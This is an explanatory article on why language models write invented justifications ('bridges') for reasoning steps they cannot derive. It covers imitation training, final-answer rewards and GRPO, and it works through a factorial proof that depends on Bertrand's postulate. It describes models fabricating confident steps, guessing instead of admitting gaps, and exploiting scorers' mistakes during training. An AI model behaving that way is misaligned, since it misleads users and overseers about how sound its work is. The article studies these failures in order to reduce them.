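# Teaching language models to flag reasoning steps they cannot derive

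## Underivable steps and the ways to flag them

Large language models are programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is usually called a reasoning trace. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had its model put the trace between one pair of tags and the answer between another. A step is a single claim in the trace, together with any justification the trace gives for it. Each step becomes part of the input for everything the model writes after it, as *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) points out, so one bad step can cause errors in much of what follows.

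A reasoning step is underivable for a model if the model cannot justify it from the premises, the earlier steps and what it knows. Models usually continue past such a step by writing a bridge, which is a plausible but invented justification or a bare assertion that lets the trace continue. A model could instead flag the step by explicitly marking it as uncertain, assumed or unproved. It could also stop the trace there, or abstain by declining to give a final answer. Researchers have tried to train models to do all of these, and most of the methods that work so far concern abstention.

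### A short proof with one hard step

For how many integers n from 2 to 1,000 is n! a perfect square? (n! is the product 1 × 2 × … × n.) The answer is 0, and the proof takes four lines:

1. Let p be the largest prime with p ≤ n.
2. Then 2p > n.
3. So p divides n! exactly once.
4. So n! is not a perfect square.

Steps 3 and 4 are easy. If 2p is greater than n, then p is the only multiple of p among the factors 1 to n. Every prime in the prime factorization of a perfect square occurs an even number of times, so a number in which some prime occurs only once can't be a square. For example, when n = 10, p is 7, and 10! = 7 × 720² is not a square because 7 occurs only once in its factorization.

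Step 2 is the difficult step, though it looks like a passing remark. It needs Bertrand's postulate, the theorem that for every m > 1 a prime lies strictly between m and 2m. Suppose step 2 fails, so that 2p ≤ n. The postulate with m = p then gives a prime q with p < q < 2p ≤ n. This contradicts the choice of p in step 1 as the largest prime no larger than n, so step 2 holds.

No result weaker than Bertrand's postulate can prove step 2 for every n. When n = 2p for a prime p, step 2 requires a prime between p and 2p, which is the postulate for prime m. Verma (2014), in *Proof of Bertrand's Postulate for n ≥ 6*, shows in two lines that this case implies all the others. Bertrand conjectured the result in 1845 and Chebyshev proved it in 1852, so a model that does not recall the theorem is unlikely to work out a proof while solving a competition problem.

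For n up to 1,000, though, a reader can settle step 2 by hand. Verma lists the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 23, 43, 83, 163, 317, 631, 1259, each less than twice the one before. Let a be the largest number on the list that is no bigger than n. The next number is greater than n and less than 2a, so n < 2a, and since p is at least a, n < 2p. The reader needs to check that the first eleven numbers are prime, but 1259 only has to be bigger than 1,000.

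Mathematicians pass over this step quickly because they know Bertrand's postulate. Erdős and Selfridge, in *The Product of Consecutive Integers Is Never a Power*, cite it to justify a more general version in part of a sentence. Students also pass over the step, with less justification. In a Physics Forums thread, *If n>1, show that n is never a perfect square* (the title omits the factorial sign after the second n), a student's proof asserts "Thus n<2p" without giving a reason, and another member replies that the line needs Bertrand's postulate. The student's line was a bridge, but the claim was true and the rest of the argument roughly right, which is typical of bridges that nobody catches.

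### Missing premises, steps out of reach and false steps

A step can be underivable because the problem lacks a premise. Suppose someone asks for how many integers n, from 2 up to some limit, n! is divisible by 100, but forgets to give the limit. Divisibility starts at n = 10, so for a limit N of 10 or more the answer is N − 9. No amount of skill can reduce this to a number, so it is sensible to ask for N. Researchers can produce such problems in bulk. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) take well-formed mathematics problems, delete one sentence containing a number, and check automatically that the remaining problem is unsolvable.

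A step may also be true but beyond the model's ability to derive, as step 2 is for a model that neither remembers Bertrand's postulate nor thinks of the list of primes. A stronger model, or the same model with a textbook, could derive the step and would have nothing to flag. Unlike a deleted premise, which is missing for every model, this kind of gap makes training data awkward to collect, because the label "underivable" can be correct for one model and wrong for another.

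The third possibility is that the step is false. For example, the claim that the largest prime p ≤ n always satisfies p > n − 10 holds for every n from 2 to 122, so somebody who tries the first hundred cases finds no exception. It fails at n = 123, because there are no primes between 113 and 127. A model cannot soundly derive this claim, so it should drop the claim and look for another route.

A model that lacks a derivation often cannot reliably tell a false step from a true one it is unable to prove, since in both cases it has only a plausible claim and some examples. The flag "I cannot prove this" is accurate whether the step is true or false. When a premise is missing, the model should instead ask the user for it, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from deleted-premise problems to hard proofs.

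### Four responses to the same gap

Suppose a model has written step 1 but cannot justify step 2. The four hypothetical responses below illustrate its options. In the first, the model invents a reason for step 2.

> Let p be the largest prime ≤ n. Primes in this range are never far apart, so p > n − 10, which gives 2p > n once n is at least 20 (smaller cases are easy). Hence p divides n! exactly once, and n! is not a square. The answer is 0.

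The answer is right, but a reader who trusts the argument also comes away with a false belief about primes. A careful reader has to check every line, because the invented one looks just like the sound ones. On finding the error at 123, that reader may well reject the whole argument, including the three sound steps. The invented line also made the argument worse, because the model used a false statement to support a true one that it needed but could not prove.

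A vague hedge does less damage but gives the reader very little.

> n! contains a large prime that appears only once, so it should never be a square. I am fairly confident that the answer is 0, though parts of this argument may need more care.

When an answer ends with a general caveat that parts of it may be wrong, the reader doesn't know which parts to doubt and can do little more than trust the whole answer a bit less. The same caveat would fit any response to any question, so if a model learned to add it everywhere, it would give users no information.

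With an explicit flag and a conditional conclusion, the response might run:

> Let p be the largest prime ≤ n. Step 2, UNPROVED: 2p > n for every n from 2 to 1,000. I have checked this up to n = 20 but cannot derive it in general. If it holds, then p divides n! exactly once, so n! is not a square and the answer is 0.

The reader now knows how much is left to check. A reader who knows number theory can name the theorem and complete the proof. Other readers can run a ten-line program over the 999 values of n, or pass that one claim to another model. Steps 3 and 4 need no rewriting afterwards. If the claim had failed for some n, only that case would need more work. Proof assistants, the programs that check formal proofs, offer a placeholder for this purpose.

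The last option is to stop.

> Let p be the largest prime ≤ n. To go on I would need 2p > n, and I cannot show it. I am stopping here.

Stopping at the gap locates the doubt as precisely as the flag does, and the reader will not mistake the result for a finished proof. But the reader can't tell whether filling the gap would be enough to complete the proof, because steps 3 and 4 were never written. This hardly matters in a four-line proof, but in a long one it could mean redoing most of the work. Stopping seems best when nothing written past the gap would be useful, which is often the case when a premise is missing.

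A flag can be hard to tell from a bridge. The difference is whether the final answer still states the assumption as a condition. Qiu and colleagues report that models faced with an incomplete problem often write something like "we need to know", then soon after "let us assume", and go on to give a definite answer. In the divisibility question, that would mean assuming a limit of 1,000 and reporting 991. The assumption is visible in the trace, but it works as a bridge because the answer is unconditional. If the model instead answered "991 if the limit is 1,000", the same assumption would be a proper flag.

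### Why declining to answer is the coarser act

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) defines abstention as refraining from a definitive answer when a query "cannot be reliably resolved". Abstention in this sense applies to the whole response. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify each response as a success, fallback or error. In their mathematics experiments, the fallback is the answer "I don't know".

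In one of the sample traces they print, the trained model works on a problem about a hexagon. It writes that it may need "specific theorems that I'm not currently recalling", and then answers "I don't know". The trace comes close to a flag, because it suggests what kind of thing is missing, and a reader who saw it might be able to help. The answer leaves that information out. A flag keeps the sound work and shows where the doubt is. In the factorial problem, answering "I don't know" would instead discard step 1, omit steps 3 and 4, and leave the user unaware that the only obstacle was a single claim about primes.

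Abstention has advantages. A program can score it without reading the reasoning, and a user who wanted only a number may find "0, provided that step 2 holds" not much more useful than "I don't know". Abstention is also better than an unmarked guess. Arora and colleagues show a trace from a model with ordinary training that ends "I'll guess 1", and they stress that such guessing leaves the user to do the checking. Flags are useful only if the reader can follow them up and the model does not put one on every line.

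The word "abstention" also covers several things. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes low-confidence abstention from refusals on safety grounds and from partial answers, where the model has something to offer but full commitment is unwarranted. A proof with one flagged step is closest to a partial answer. Ravikumar's scoring proposal deals only with low-confidence abstention on questions with discrete answers. It leaves partial answers open, which is understandable, since they are much harder to score.

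Judging steps one at a time does not by itself produce flags either. In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* the model decides whether to keep each new step or reject it and sample another. This may well give better traces, but the rejected step disappears, and if its replacement covers the same gap more smoothly, the reader sees no sign of a problem.

### How training assigns credit

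Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example traces by making the example's token more probable at each position, without scoring the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares training methods using a general formula in which every token of an example has the same weight, 1, whether it belongs to a sound step or to a bridge. DeepSeek-AI used imitation twice while building DeepSeek-R1, first on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning and later on a larger mixture that included reasoning and other material.

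An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final answer. For the factorial question, a short program compares the model's answer with 0 and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI trained a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for using the tags properly, and placed no constraint on the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Outcome rewards are appealing because they take little computation and can produce gains this large.

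A process reward scores individual steps. It needs a verifier, meaning a model or program that judges whether a step is valid, often one trained on human labels. The main attraction, according to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), is that step-by-step scores can catch a trace that goes wrong in the middle and still reaches the correct answer, as the first of the four responses does. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that scoring models trained on step judgements gave better results than those trained on outcomes at every amount of data tried. But the verifier has to be good. DeepSeek-AI used no learned scorer of either kind for its reasoning tasks because it had found that models come to exploit the scorer's mistakes in large-scale training.

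GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that turns such rewards into changes in the model. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 of them in the case of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each response i gets a reward r_i, and its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of 16 responses to the factorial question end in 0 and get a reward of 1, while the other 4 get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +0.58 and each of the others has an advantage of about −1.73.

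In *DeepSeekMath*'s method for outcome rewards, every token in a response receives that response's advantage, so the sentence justifying step 2 gets +0.58 if the answer is 0, regardless of its content. With process rewards, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and the steps after it, so step 2 can receive a different advantage from step 4. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards also make every advantage zero when all the responses in a group earn the same reward. If all 16 responses end in 0, the model learns nothing from the question, even if it invented a reason for step 2 in 15 of them and admitted in the other that it had none.

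## Why imitation teaches models to bridge gaps

At each position in an expert's trace, supervised fine-tuning penalises the model according to the probability it gave to the token the expert wrote there. Over a trace of T tokens the loss is

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}),

and training adjusts the model to make L smaller. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the learner could have derived what the tokens claim.

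Suppose an expert's proof about n! contains the words "clearly 2p > n", and the learner doesn't know Bertrand's postulate. Suppose also that the learner gives "clearly" a probability of 5% at that position and gives 60% to a word that would open a flag, such as "UNPROVED". The loss there is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, compared with about 0.1 if the learner had given "clearly" 90%. Training to reduce this loss raises the score of "clearly" and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the learner gave it, so the flag's score falls the most. The higher the probability the learner gives the flag, the more training lowers the flag's score.

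The later tokens add to the problem. When the model trains on step 3, its input already contains the expert's "2p > n", so it practices building on a claim it could not have established. The same tokens and loss are good training for a model that has already learned the postulate.

### The behaviour-cloning argument

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made an early version of this argument. (Behaviour cloning is another name for imitation.) He considers a learner with less information than the person it copies. The expert acted on some fact h that the learner cannot see, so the best the learner can do is to average over the possibilities:

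P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling an action x from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a guess at h and then acting as confidently as if the guess were an observation. Gao worries most that this "fails silently", because the model gives no sign that it has guessed.

He extends the point to learners that have all the expert's information but are worse at working out what follows from it. His example is a calculator that costs a little to use. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the human it copies should use the calculator more often than the human did, but it will use it only about as often. Step 2 of the factorial proof is such a case, since the learner has every premise and lacks only the derivation. Conversely, a learner that is better than its expert will copy checks, and presumably flags, that it doesn't need.

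The argument became better known through a 2023 talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. According to The Decoder, he described fine-tuning as learning a function that operates on knowledge the model already has. If the model has learned from its original training data that Star Wars is science fiction, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to report what it knows. If it has never come across the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to give an answer it doesn't know. The people who write the training answers can't avoid this, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman thought imitation could teach a model how to express uncertainty or admit an error, but not when to do so.

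Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spells out the argument and is more careful about what happens when the answer is new to the model. The model may memorise that question and answer, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. If it generalises instead, it learns to make things up. Memorising a proof step would be more useful than Goldberg allows, since a model that has memorised 2p > n can use it in other proofs. The harm comes from the broader habit of writing "clearly" before whatever inequality the next step needs.

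All three authors look to reinforcement learning for a remedy, reasoning that a model that produces its own answers will lose reward when it is overconfident. Whether it does depends on what the reward measures. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025, a type that developers train with reinforcement learning, and found that they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

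### Why finished solutions admit so little

Imitation could still teach flagging if experts flagged often, but they publish solutions after solving the problem and discard most of the attempts where they got stuck.

Developers repeat this selection when they build training sets from a model's own output. In rejection sampling, they draw several traces for each problem and keep the ones that end in the correct answer. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which studies skipped steps in training traces, includes an experiment with four samples per problem. Rejection sampling would discard a factorial trace in which the model honestly stopped at step 2, because it has no final answer, but would keep the trace that justifies step 2 with a false claim about gaps between primes, because it ends in the correct answer, 0.

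Experts also omit steps they consider trivial. *Mind the Gap* gives this as the cause of "Thought Leaps", its term for one or more intermediate steps missing between two adjacent steps. The data therefore contains unmarked gaps. When a number theorist writes "clearly", the step is clear to someone with that training, but a model that learns from the text copies the word without having the background that made it true.

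### Labels that fit only one learner

Suppose an editor tries to repair the data by going through the solutions and marking the hard steps. Whether the mark on step 2 is right depends on who is learning from it:

| Text in the training trace | Learner can derive step 2 | Learner cannot derive step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Clearly 2p > n" | Accurate | Teaches a bridge |
| "UNPROVED: 2p > n" | Teaches a needless flag | Accurate |

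No fixed text is accurate in both columns. The labels in a data set can all be correct only for models that can derive exactly the same steps, which in practice means one model at one point in its training. For example, once the model learns Bertrand's postulate, the flag on step 2 is no longer correct.

Copying a stronger model's flags doesn't avoid this problem. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to hallucinate more, and Goldberg adds that it may also learn to abstain on questions where it knows the answer and ChatGPT did not. In proofs, hallucination seems likely to be the more common error, since a stronger model is unlikely to flag a step that is hard only for the weaker one.

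### Tests on factual questions

Researchers first tested the argument on short factual questions, where it is comparatively easy to find out what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question ten times, each with a different set of worked examples, and took the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was correct. They sorted facts that the model got right at least once into three grades of known, with the highest grade for those where the top answer was correct every time.

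They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had not yet learned most of them. The damage came with longer training. A linear fit to the results gave

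accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned),

with accuracy in percent and an R² of 0.86. In the most extreme case, the model trained on unknown facts alone, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after 50 passes.

Labels of what the model knew quickly became outdated in the same run. By the end, accuracy on test questions from the highest grade of known had dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%, so a "known" label from before training was wrong for over 40% of them. The model had also learned every unknown fact in its training set, so the "unknown" labels on those facts were wrong too.

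Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a data set that was half known and half unknown. With the original answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training went on. With the new labels, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8%, while the share it answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6%. The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because the second excludes abstentions. At the best stopping point, the model trained with the new labels answered about 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest, compared with 43% correct and 57% incorrect for the model trained with the original answers. For most purposes, the drop in wrong answers is worth the loss of some correct ones.

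These results fit Schulman's argument but don't quite prove it. The model might have become worse at recalling facts it used to know because it learned to guess, or because the new facts interfered with the old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence for interference from Sun and colleagues, who found that after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Also, Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

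Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the guessing habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model which can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning what such answers tend to look like. It should then give this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. The correct answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one version, and were half B and half C in another. On unfamiliar test questions, each model's predictions approached the distribution of answers it had seen for unfamiliar training questions. Both models still favoured the right letter on familiar questions.

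Their second experiment, on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, helps show where to put the labels. When the training questions labelled "I don't know" were the ones unfamiliar to the model, it gave that answer more often as test questions became less familiar. With the same number of labels placed regardless of familiarity, the model's rate of abstaining was unrelated to how familiar the test questions were. This is good evidence that the labels must be placed according to what is unfamiliar to the model being trained. If proofs work the same way, a model's blind guess at a step it can't derive would be whatever experts usually write at such steps, which is often "clearly" or "it is well known that".

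### R-Tuning and its limits for steps

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao et al., 2023) had already turned learner-relative labels into a training method. The model first answers every training question. Each example then keeps its correct answer and gains a follow-up question asking whether the model is sure. The target reply is "I am sure" if the model's own answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This is closer to flagging than to abstention because the answer stays in place, but the flag covers the whole answer.

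The researchers scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model's correct answers are its most confident ones. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 68.87 with R-Tuning against 51.93 with ordinary fine-tuning, and on subjects left out of the training data it scored 77.41 against 67.38. On unseen parts of ParaRel, a set of factual questions, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's score by 13 points but lowered LLaMA-7B's by more than 3. The smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, scored about 25 on MMLU with either method, roughly what random guessing would give with four options. The labelling rule may partly explain this, because it marks a lucky guess as "sure".

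Luck is a much bigger problem for reasoning steps. A learner that has checked 2p > n up to n = 20 may write exactly the line the expert wrote without knowing how to prove it. R-Tuning's rule would label the step "I am sure" because the two lines match. A variant of the method measures how much ten sampled answers disagree, without using correct answers. It would fail here too, since all ten samples might well assert 2p > n.

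A label for a step has to record whether the learner can derive the claim, and testing that means asking the learner for a derivation and checking it. This would take a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues needed 170 model runs to classify each one-line fact, more than 15 million in all, even with an answer key.

### Filling in the skipped steps

Another approach is to repair the traces and leave the learner's knowledge alone. *Mind the Gap* first deleted steps from the solutions in MetaMathQA, a mathematics training set, and found that the most severe deletions cut the accuracy of models trained on them by up to 27.83%. It then introduced CoT-Bridge, a model that finds leaps and writes the missing steps. (The name uses "bridge" for any inserted step, sound or not.) The model was trained on complete solutions, most with one to three steps removed and about a fifth left intact so that it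 would also learn when to add nothing. On held-out examples, 78% of the leaps it reported were in the right place, compared with 34% for a general-purpose model ten times its size.

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 49.74% over six mathematics benchmarks after training on a filled version of the NuminaMath data set, up from 43.87% with the original. The gain from filling MetaMathQA was smaller, from 33.09% to 34.44%. For a smaller Qwen model trained on NuminaMath, inserting steps at detected leaps gained 3.39 points, compared with 0.64 for inserting them at random positions. MathFimer, a related method by Yan and colleagues (2025), also expands the steps in existing solutions.

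Filling leaps should make some flags unnecessary. If the filled trace derives 2p > n from Bertrand's postulate, a learner that has learned the postulate but didn't apply it can follow the derivation and may find similar ones later. For a learner that hasn't learned the postulate, the filled trace replaces one unsupported line with another. The filler could go on to prove the postulate, which might be worth doing for one famous theorem, but it has no way to determine where to stop. *Mind the Gap* defines a leap using a function V(s_k, s_{k+1}), which is true when the move from one step to the next is sufficiently detailed and sound. The function doesn't take the learner as an input, so the same move counts as complete for every model.

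CoT-Bridge can also invent steps, because it learned by imitation to supply whatever is missing and its training data gave it no way to report a leap it could not fill. When the researchers had a separate verifier score the steps it added to NuminaMath, 83.51% scored above 0.9 out of 1 and 2.08% scored below 0.1. That 2.08% is some 34,000 of about 1.6 million added steps. Removing them did not improve the trained model, whose accuracy was 55.04% without them and 56.26% with them. The researchers suggest that there was little noise to remove and that the verifier misjudges some useful steps. A benchmark that checks only final answers may also be insensitive to tens of thousands of bad justifications.

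Even if every gap were filled perfectly, the traces would be more detailed but still all finished arguments, so the model would see no examples of what to do when it can't derive a step. If Kang and colleagues' account carries over to proofs, a model trained on these traces may bridge such a step with a longer and more convincing argument than before. The experiments in *Mind the Gap* measure accuracy and the quality of the filled steps, so they don't show whether this happens.

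A leap detector could still be useful for flagging. After it finds a leap, the learner itself could try several times to fill it, with a verifier checking each attempt. A successful derivation would go into the trace, or a flag would if every attempt failed. This would apply R-Tuning to individual steps, and the labels would need to be remade every time the learner improved.

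## Why final-answer rewards give no credit for admitting a gap

Reinforcement learning can undo the habit of guessing, as Gao, Schulman and Goldberg hoped, only if a wrong guess costs something. Under the simplest outcome reward it costs nothing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

while a model that writes "I don't know" gets 0. Guessing is therefore better for every p above zero. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a random guess has an expected reward of 0.001, which is more than an honest abstention earns.

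*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version for binary graders, which give only 0 or 1 and give every abstention 0. Under any beliefs about the question, at least one answer has some chance of earning 1, so abstaining is never the best response. This holds for every model, including stronger models that guess right more often and models that can search the web.

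### Stopping and flagging under the same reward

A model that stops at a step it can't derive gets no reward, because its trace has no final answer to compare with the key. Flagging the step and continuing doesn't change the reward. A trace that contains "UNPROVED: 2p > n" and ends in the correct answer, 0, gets a reward of 1, and so does a trace that supports the same step with a false claim about gaps between primes.

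Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses to a hard problem. Two are right, five are wrong, and one stops honestly at a step the model can't derive. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives these advantages:

| Response | Number in group | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.58 |
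| Honest stop | 1 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training with final-answer rewards discourages stopping to admit a gap exactly as much as giving a confident wrong answer. Whenever any other response in the group succeeds, the response that stopped gets a reward below the group's mean, so training on problems that the model sometimes solves will tend to eliminate stopping.

A flag gets +1.73 if its trace reaches the right answer and −0.58 if it doesn't. If flagged traces are right a quarter of the time, like the others, the average is 0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58, or about zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages flags. But a model that flags honestly will probably do so most often in traces where it is struggling. If only one flagged trace in ten were right, the average would be about −0.35, and flags would become rarer even though they caused none of the failures.

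Expressing doubt can earn reward if it makes the model reconsider a step. When writing "I haven't shown this" leads the model to a derivation or a better approach, it reaches the right answer more often, and training reinforces the phrase. The model then learns to use doubt as part of its search, but it has no incentive to repeat the doubt in the final answer if the search fails.

A group in which all eight responses earn 0 gives no signal, just like one in which all eight are right. All-zero groups will be most common on problems far beyond the model's ability, where stopping would be most appropriate. If the model bridges a gap with a step it cannot derive in seven responses and honestly stops in the eighth, and all eight earn 0, then every response gets an advantage of zero. If one of the seven happens to reach the right answer, the mean reward becomes 0.125 and the standard deviation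 0.33, so that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the honest stop gets −0.38. The rarer the success, the larger its advantage, which is useful when the success comes from a real insight and harmful when it comes from luck.

### Errors from pretraining

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the text in a large collection. They show that this stage produces confident errors even if the text contains none.

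Their argument uses the language model as a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, of which V are valid and E are errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Classify a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Each error that passes adds 1/(2E) to the classifier's error rate, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice as much. After an allowance for valid statements that fail the test, the result is

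(rate of generated errors) ≥ 2 × (rate of misclassification) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability those statements have in the training text. It should be small after pretraining, since otherwise rescaling those probabilities would lower the model's loss. So a model that can't tell valid statements of some kind from invalid ones will also generate many invalid ones.

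Birthdays are the standard example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones and no pattern connects people to dates. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen only once is an estimate of how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because the training text repeats them many times. The lower bound on errors still holds when the training text includes many examples of "I don't know", so adding such examples doesn't remove the errors.

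By the same reasoning, a pretrained model should seldom misstate Bertrand's postulate, which appears in many textbooks, but may well invent the content of a lemma found in only one paper. The one-off result applies less well to derivations. Step 2 of the factorial proof follows from the postulate by a short argument. A model might find that argument without having seen it, or miss it despite having seen the postulate many times.

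### Benchmarks that count only right answers

Developers try to remove these errors in later training, but Kalai and colleagues argue in their preprint that the usual way of scoring models undermines this effort. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including the mathematics benchmarks MATH and Omni-MATH, grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

In the *Nature* version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested what this scoring would mean for a developer deciding whether to adopt a fix. The fix has the model answer twice, check whether the two answers agree, and abstain if they don't. They tried it on four leading models of late 2025 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They reported accuracy and a net score that subtracts wrong answers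 from right ones, and the difference between the two gives the share of wrong answers:

| Model | Right, without fix → with fix | Wrong, without fix → with fix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

In every model, the fix removed more wrong answers than right ones. In GPT-5, it removed 30 points of wrong answers and 7 points of right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would still reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues propose to correct this incentive by stating the penalty for an error in the question. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how often developers reject a fix like this one to protect their leaderboard position.

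### Abstention before and after reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models decline to answer when they should. It draws on 20 data sets and includes over 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, missing details or no known answer. It counts caveats and partial answers as abstention, so it would also pick up many flags if they appeared in the final response. A language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

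AbstentionBench is best known for finding that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. This figure comes from comparing DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct. The comparison is fair in that each reasoning model started from the model it is paired with, but two pairs are a small sample. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating other models' reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, so the 24% is only indirect evidence about outcome rewards.

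The benchmark has more direct results for Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during imitation and the next stage, which trains on preferences between responses. It then fell after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. However, abstention on questions with missing details had already dropped sharply during imitation. Kirichenko and colleagues found consistent results at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

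Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved accuracy, while abstention stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. A similar experiment with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than the final responses did, but the models still ended with definite answers. An outcome reward would be expected to produce this pattern, since it doesn't penalize doubt in the trace but gives no reward when doubt replaces the answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar mismatch, in which reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but don't abstain on the unsolvable ones.

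Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) ran the cleanest test of the reward itself in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. A right answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

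On word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models refused at most 1% of the time after training. The models were already poor at refusing before training, which may be why so little of the behaviour remained.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and two of the other models refused about 80%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model refused only 4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 90% under the standard training. The recovery in refusals is good evidence that the lack of reward for refusing caused most of the loss.

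But the new reward still gives no credit for admitting a gap in a solvable problem. If the model can't find the answer, an honest refusal earns 0 and a guess earns p, just as before. The reward therefore encourages the model to look for missing premises, but not to admit that it can't prove a step such as 2p > n.

### People and models as judges

A program can compare a number with an answer key, but it can't grade an essay or most informal proofs that way. For such work, developers often get rewards from people who choose between two responses, or from a reward model trained to predict those choices. These rewards could favor a proof that flags a gap over one that bridges it without a derivation.

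The best-known contrary evidence comes from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), in which Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave an open reward model questions about capital cities with answers phrased in different ways. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedges scored −1.86. Because the phrasing varied over the same kind of question, the lower scores for hedges look like a real penalty on doubt.

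Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that raters had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text, and plain text 9% more often than confident text. These differences are small and may partly reflect accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confident ones 53%, so raters who reject wrong answers will also reject many hedges.

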